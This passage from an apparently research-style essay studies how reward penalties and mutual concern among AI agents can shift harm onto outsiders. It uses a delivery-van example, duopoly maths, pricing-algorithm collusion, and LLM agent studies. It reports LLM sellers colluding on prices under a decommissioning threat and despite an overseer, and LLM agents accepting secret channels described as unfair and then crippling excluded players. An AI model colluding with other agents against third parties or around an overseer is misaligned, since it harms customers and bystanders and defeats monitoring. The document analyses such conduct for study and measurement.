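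The study shows these assistants neglecting a party that their training didn't count. It doesn't show a penalty displacing harm, because none of the assistants had a harm penalty. It is still relevant to displacement, because it supports the weaker claim that an agent trained to serve one party will often take things away from another party in the same space, even without a reward for doing so.

Yang and colleagues also tried to remedy this by adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. They used 110 other layouts, where an agent had to pick up a key before its goal counted. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. Serving both raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose significantly, and the user's fell significantly. The delivery firm would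 face the same kind of loss. Counting the boat dwellers fully, with λ above 5/6, moves its van from D to C, and the firm loses 4 points a day.

### Few experiments measure the rest

A direct test of displacement would penalise an agent for harm to some parties and then measure harm to the others. A short search found very few experiments similar to this, and none that shows a penalty moving harm onto a party the penalty leaves out.

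*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closest to studying this kind of harm. Its language-model agents work on shared files, and a favour from one agent to another can break something that an absent team relies on. When the researchers lowered the agents' scores for such harm and gave them repeated feedback about it, the share of favours that harmed an absent team fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of tasks completed by the agents that needed favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, while the agents that granted favours did about as well as before.

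Nearly every completed task involved a favour, so harmful favours fell from about 34% of tasks to 17%. If the agents had only done fewer favours, with the same share of them harmful, the figure would have been 31%. Most of the improvement therefore came from safer favours. This is good evidence that harm to the absent teams really fell, though the agents asking for help were somewhat worse off. But the penalty counted harm to the absent teams, and the experiment did not measure effects on anyone beyond them and the two agents.

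In the garden fence and single-key factory examples from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, harm moves only between parties that the penalty counts. In the factory, once the weight on the other agent's reward passes 1, the learner lets the other agent go first. The learner's score then falls from −25 to −33 and the other agent's rises from −33 to −25, so the total loss stays the same.

Other experiments measure outcomes only for the parties they were designed to help. Helou tracked pollution and the combined reward of two parties. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) compares ways to divide a shared penalty among agents that learn together, such as three buildings that manage their own energy devices. In one driving task, learning each agent's share of a common penalty gave better welfare and safety than learning a separate penalty for each agent. Welfare in that task is the sum of the agents' returns,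 so it would not include a loss to anyone else.

The lack of examples is weak evidence that displacement is rare, because an experiment that records harm only to counted parties cannot detect it.

### How to tell reduction from displacement

A better experiment could borrow from Choudhury and colleagues' benchmark, which pairs each task in which the obvious favour does harm with a matching task. The matching task has the same jobs and solutions, but no absent team depends on the file. Applying this to the delivery agent gives three versions of the town, each with and without a penalty. Each cell shows the route, the harm to residents and the harm to boat dwellers, in that order.

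| Version of the town | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No canal road | A: 6, 0 | C: 0, 0 |
| Canal road, no boats | A: 6, 0 | D: 0, 0 |
| Canal road, occupied boats | A: 6, 0 | D: 0, 8 |

The training records show harm to residents falling from 6 to 0 in all three towns, so the difference between them appears only when harm to the boat dwellers is measured separately. The first row shows the penalty's effect when harm can't be moved to anyone it leaves out. The second confirms that the 8 units of harm in the third are due to the presence of the boats, not another feature of the canal road. The λ = 0 column distinguishes displacement from neglect, because harm that occurs without a penalty can't have been displaced by one.

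The experimenter should choose the uncounted party before training and exclude its losses from both the reward and the choice of which trained policy to keep. The experiment should use several values of λ, because at λ = 0.1 the van would stay on A and no harm would shift to the uncounted party. The results should list the harms to each party separately, because adding them together would count a unit of harm to a resident as equal to a unit of harm to a boat dweller.

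A failure to find displacement could also mean that the agent never discovered the escape. Before training any agent, Osei tested two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covered dirt had an average sensor reading of 24.0 and made no deliveries, while the policy that always delivered dirt had an average reading of 23.9 and made 3.6 deliveries on average. A similar check would establish that an escape exists and earns reward, so the experimenter could learn something from a penalised agent that doesn't use it.

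Yang and colleagues' gridworld would suit such a test, though it would need a second bystander and a penalty for disempowering the first. The test would show whether the second bystander loses more influence as the penalty increases.

In a simulator, the experimenter knows whom the penalty leaves out, but a firm checking for harm on real streets can overlook the same people its penalty omits. The van's records can narrow the search, because a change of route can move harm to other people only if the van goes somewhere more often than before. After raising λ, the firm could find the roads where its traffic has increased and ask the people there about harm from the van, including those without a street address.

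## Agents that cooperate at the expense of outsiders

The van on the canal road harmed the boat dwellers because the new route was an easy way to spare the residents. Agents can also harm outsiders just by taking better care of each other. Prosocial rewards, which add other agents' rewards to an agent's own, have helped learners cooperate in several social dilemmas. But in some dilemmas, people outside the group are better off if the agents fail to cooperate. The standard example is two firms that sell to the same customers.

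### Two firms and their customers

Suppose the two van firms from the loading bay also sell deliveries in the same town. Each firm chooses to offer either 3 or 4 deliveries per day. A delivery costs the firm nothing, and its price is 12 minus the total number on offer. The firms earn the following profits, with the first firm's listed first.

| | Other firm offers 3 | Other firm offers 4 |
|---|---|---|
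| **First firm offers 3** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| **First firm offers 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

For the firms, cooperating means offering 3. If one firm offers 4 instead, its gain and the other firm's loss are the same as at the loading bay, so a weight above 2/3 on the other's profit, or on harm to the other, is again enough to make a firm cooperate.

This dilemma differs in that it has customers. Their surplus, the amount they would have been willing to pay minus the amount they do pay, is $Q^2/2$ when the firms make $Q$ deliveries in total. If each firm goes from 4 deliveries to 3, the surplus falls from 32 to 18.

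The result is the same if the firms can offer any quantity. Let firm $i$ offer $q_i$, let the other offer $q_j$, and let each give weight $w$ to the other's profit. Firm $i$ then maximises

$$(q_i + w q_j)(12 - q_i - q_j)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $12 = 2q_i + (1+w)q_j$, and when the firms offer equal amounts,

$$q = \frac{12}{3+w}$$

Selfish firms therefore offer 4 each, and firms that value each other's profit fully offer 3 each. (With $w = 1$ only the total of 6 matters, so uneven splits are equally good by the firms' objective.)

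| Each firm maximises | Deliveries | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | 8 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Both firms' profit | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Both firms' profit and customers' surplus | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

When the firms start to care about each other, they gain 4 between them and the customers lose 14. Nobody gets the other 10, because two deliveries that customers wanted, and that would have cost nothing, no longer happen. This is displacement, since each firm does less harm to the other at the expense of customers, whose losses neither firm counts.

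The last row shows the result reversed. If each firm also gives the customers' surplus a weight $v$, it offers

$$q = \frac{12}{3 + w - 2v}$$

With full weight on everyone, the price falls to 0 and total welfare reaches its maximum, but the firms earn nothing, so they would be unlikely to choose this objective. When $w = 1$, a weight of 1/2 on the customers produces the same outcome as two selfish firms. With any smaller positive weight, the customers do worse than that, even though the firms' objective includes them.

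A penalty that counts only the customers' losses is less demanding. If the baseline is their surplus under selfish firms, 32, then any penalty weight of at least 1/2 keeps two fully prosocial firms at 8 deliveries and a price of 4, and the firms still earn 16 each. But if the baseline is the customers' surplus on the previous day, and the firms were already charging 6, the penalty is zero as long as they keep charging 6.

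Firms' concern for each other hurts customers more when there are more firms. Five selfish firms would offer 2 deliveries each and leave the customers a surplus of 50. If each of the five maximised the group's profit instead, they would offer 6 deliveries in total, the same total as two such firms, and the surplus would fall to 18.

### People in the same position

The firms ignore their customers because nothing in the firms' objective refers to customers. People may care about bystanders anyway, so economists have tested whether people cooperate less when cooperation hurts someone outside the group.

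Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, found that this kind of cooperation fell significantly when it harmed outsiders. *Conspiracy Against the Public* found the opposite in a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Its subjects cooperated more in a version where a player who defected also contributed to a public good, so that two players who cooperated gained at the public's expense.

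Theories of social preferences can explain the 2014 result, because someone who cares about outcomes for everyone should be reluctant to harm a bystander. *Conspiracy Against the Public* contrasts these with sociological theories in which two people may stick together more closely when outsiders would gain from a split. The form of the harm may also matter, since cooperating in that game meant withholding a benefit from the public, which may feel less like doing harm.

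*Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation could harm a passive third person. This possibility mainly reduced cooperation among guilt-averse women. Without the third person, men and women cooperated equally often. These experiments differ in the direction of the average effect, so even in people, we can't assume that a disposition to cooperate comes with concern for outsiders.

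### Pricing algorithms

Learning agents can also learn to charge high prices even when they give no weight to each other's profit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, each learning from its own profit. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

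Researchers usually measure this with an index that *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) describes. It is 0% when the sellers compete fully and 100% when they do as well as a single monopolist. If the index is scaled by profit, two delivery firms that earned 17 each would score 50%. Their customers would have a surplus of about 27.5, having lost about a third of what they would lose under full collusion. The index measures only how well the sellers do, so the customers' loss has to be calculated separately.

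Calvano and colleagues explained the high prices as the result of a learned threat. If one agent cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. Later work supports the finding of high prices but has cast doubt on this explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the experiment and confirmed that undercutting for a single period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. It then calculated the best possible deviation against each trained partner, which raised profit by 17.5% on average. The agents kept prices high because they had never tried the deviations that would have been profitable.

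*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* likewise found no credible threats between pretrained pricing policies. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) obtained high prices from a much simpler program that has no means of punishing anyone. It estimates demand with a faulty model and then sets the price that looks best. Missing information can also raise prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that Q-learning sellers studied by Asker and colleagues reached competitive prices when they could see what every price would have earned, but higher prices when they saw only what their own price had earned.

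A price of 6 costs customers the same whether a threat or a statistical mistake produced it, but the cause matters for predicting where high prices will appear. When *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* froze trained agents and paired them with partners from other runs, coordination fell by 80%. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews earlier work in which agents that had colluded also priced competitively against new opponents. High prices among agents that trained together are therefore weak evidence of how agents will price when they meet for the first time in a market.

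*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews some evidence from real markets. In German towns with just two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software simply set prices better, one would expect a lone adopter's margin to rise too, so the pattern suggests that the increase came from how the two programs interacted. The review also notes that most of the research concerns two sellers, and that theory and experiments with people both suggest collusion is harder to sustain among more sellers. This difficulty is less reassuring if a designer builds mutual concern into the rewards, because then no agent has an incentive to leave the arrangement.

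### Language models that sell metal

Most pricing experiments represent buyers with a formula, but *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used language models as both buyers and sellers. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the competitive price was $90. In each of 30 rounds, an agent could trade one lot, and a trade took place when a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price. Each agent was instructed to make as much profit as possible for its own company.

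The researchers ran ten sessions in which the sellers could message each other and ten in which they couldn't. They also tested adding a message from the sellers' chief executive that threatened to decommission them if their margins were too thin, and adding an overseer that watched for collusion. The paper doesn't report what the buyers gained, so the last column gives a rough estimate based on the sellers' profit and the average price.

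| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' total gain (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 980 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 410 |
| Messages and pressure | 96.26 | 378 | 90 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 365 | 800 |
| Messages, pressure and oversight | 96.16 | 450 | 110 |

With messages, the sellers coordinated more and asked for higher and more similar prices, but they earned less in total, probably because they sold less. Dividing their profit by the margin on each lot gives about 43 trades with messages and 79 without. Each missed trade cost buyers and sellers $20 between them, so both sides appear to have lost.

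The estimate uses the average price per round as the average price per trade, and the uncertainty is large because each condition had ten sessions. The 95% intervals for the first two rows overlap on both price and profit. The effect of pressure on price is much clearer, with an interval of 95.84 to 96.60. Oversight lowered prices when there was no pressure but made almost no difference under pressure.

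The sellers ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a group can coordinate and hurt outsiders without gaining from it. An experimenter who looked only at the sellers' profit would conclude that the cooperation had failed, and would miss most of the harm.

### Two agents against two in Cleanup

Two cooperating agents can do even more damage when they can act on the others directly. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) adapts Cleanup, the game in which agents pick apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. An agent could also freeze a neighbour for five steps, so that the neighbour could not pick apples. Four small language models played 20 games of 30 steps each.

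Partway through, the researchers offered two of the four agents either a private message channel or shared strategic advice, which they received if both accepted. The offer described the tool as unfair to the other players. In a separate test of twelve models, ten accepted such offers at least 98% of the time. The researchers did not train the agents, so any change came from what they read and wrote. The table gives average scores per game.

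| Tool | Pair, before | Pair, after | Other two, before | Other two, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
| Shared advice | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

The outsiders' score fell by more than 90%, and the pair's score did not change significantly with either tool. The four agents' combined score fell by about half. There was no comparable drop in runs with no tool. Each condition had only three runs, and games within a run depend on each other, but a drop as large as the outsiders' is hard to attribute to chance.

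Zeng and Rudzicz conclude from cumulative scores that the pair gained in both conditions, but their figures give little support to this for private messages. After the channel opened, the pair averaged 5.87, while the same two agents averaged 5.96 in the corresponding games of the runs with no tool. With shared advice, the pair did score higher, at 6.61 against 5.62.

The pair may have gained so little because the agents did too little of the river cleaning that keeps the apples growing. Before the private channel opened, the other two agents spent 31% of their actions cleaning and the pair spent 3%. Afterwards the outsiders' share fell to 0.6% and the pair's rose only to about 4%. The pair that received advice cleaned more, about 12% of the time, and also scored higher.

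The same tools had a different effect in a card game that involves bluffing. The private channel raised the pair's score from 10.33 to 31.80 per game, while the other two players' average barely changed, from 2.99 to 3.06. The insiders' gain is therefore not enough to determine the outsiders' loss, even for the same kind of cooperation.

Objectives that mention outsiders can help. In tests by Choudhury and colleagues, the penalty made favours safer for absent teams without any training. The researchers only showed it to the agents, in their instructions and in a running record.

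### What to measure

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) builds the outsiders into its definition of collusion. Let $W$ be the discounted total of a third party's welfare over time. Agents collude only if they earn more than they would in the selfish equilibrium and

$$W(\text{what they do}) < W(\text{selfish equilibrium})$$

The two delivery firms meet this condition because their customers' surplus is 18 instead of 32. The definition also requires the agents to sustain the outcome by punishing anyone who deviates. Firms that hold back from competing because their rewards include each other's profit would not qualify, though their customers would lose just as much. The inequality is the useful part of the definition for measuring harm, and it applies whatever makes the agents cooperate.

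This test's baseline is modest. Customers with a surplus of 32 count as unharmed, although they could have had 72. If selfish agents already harm outsiders a lot, cooperative agents can pass the test without reducing that harm. Experimenters therefore need to report outsiders' outcomes under both selfish and cooperative training, as well as the difference between them.

The agents' joint return can't replace either figure. At the loading bay, cooperation raises the two firms' total from 2 to 6 and affects nobody else. In the delivery market, it also raises their total by 4, from 32 to 36, but the customers lose 14.
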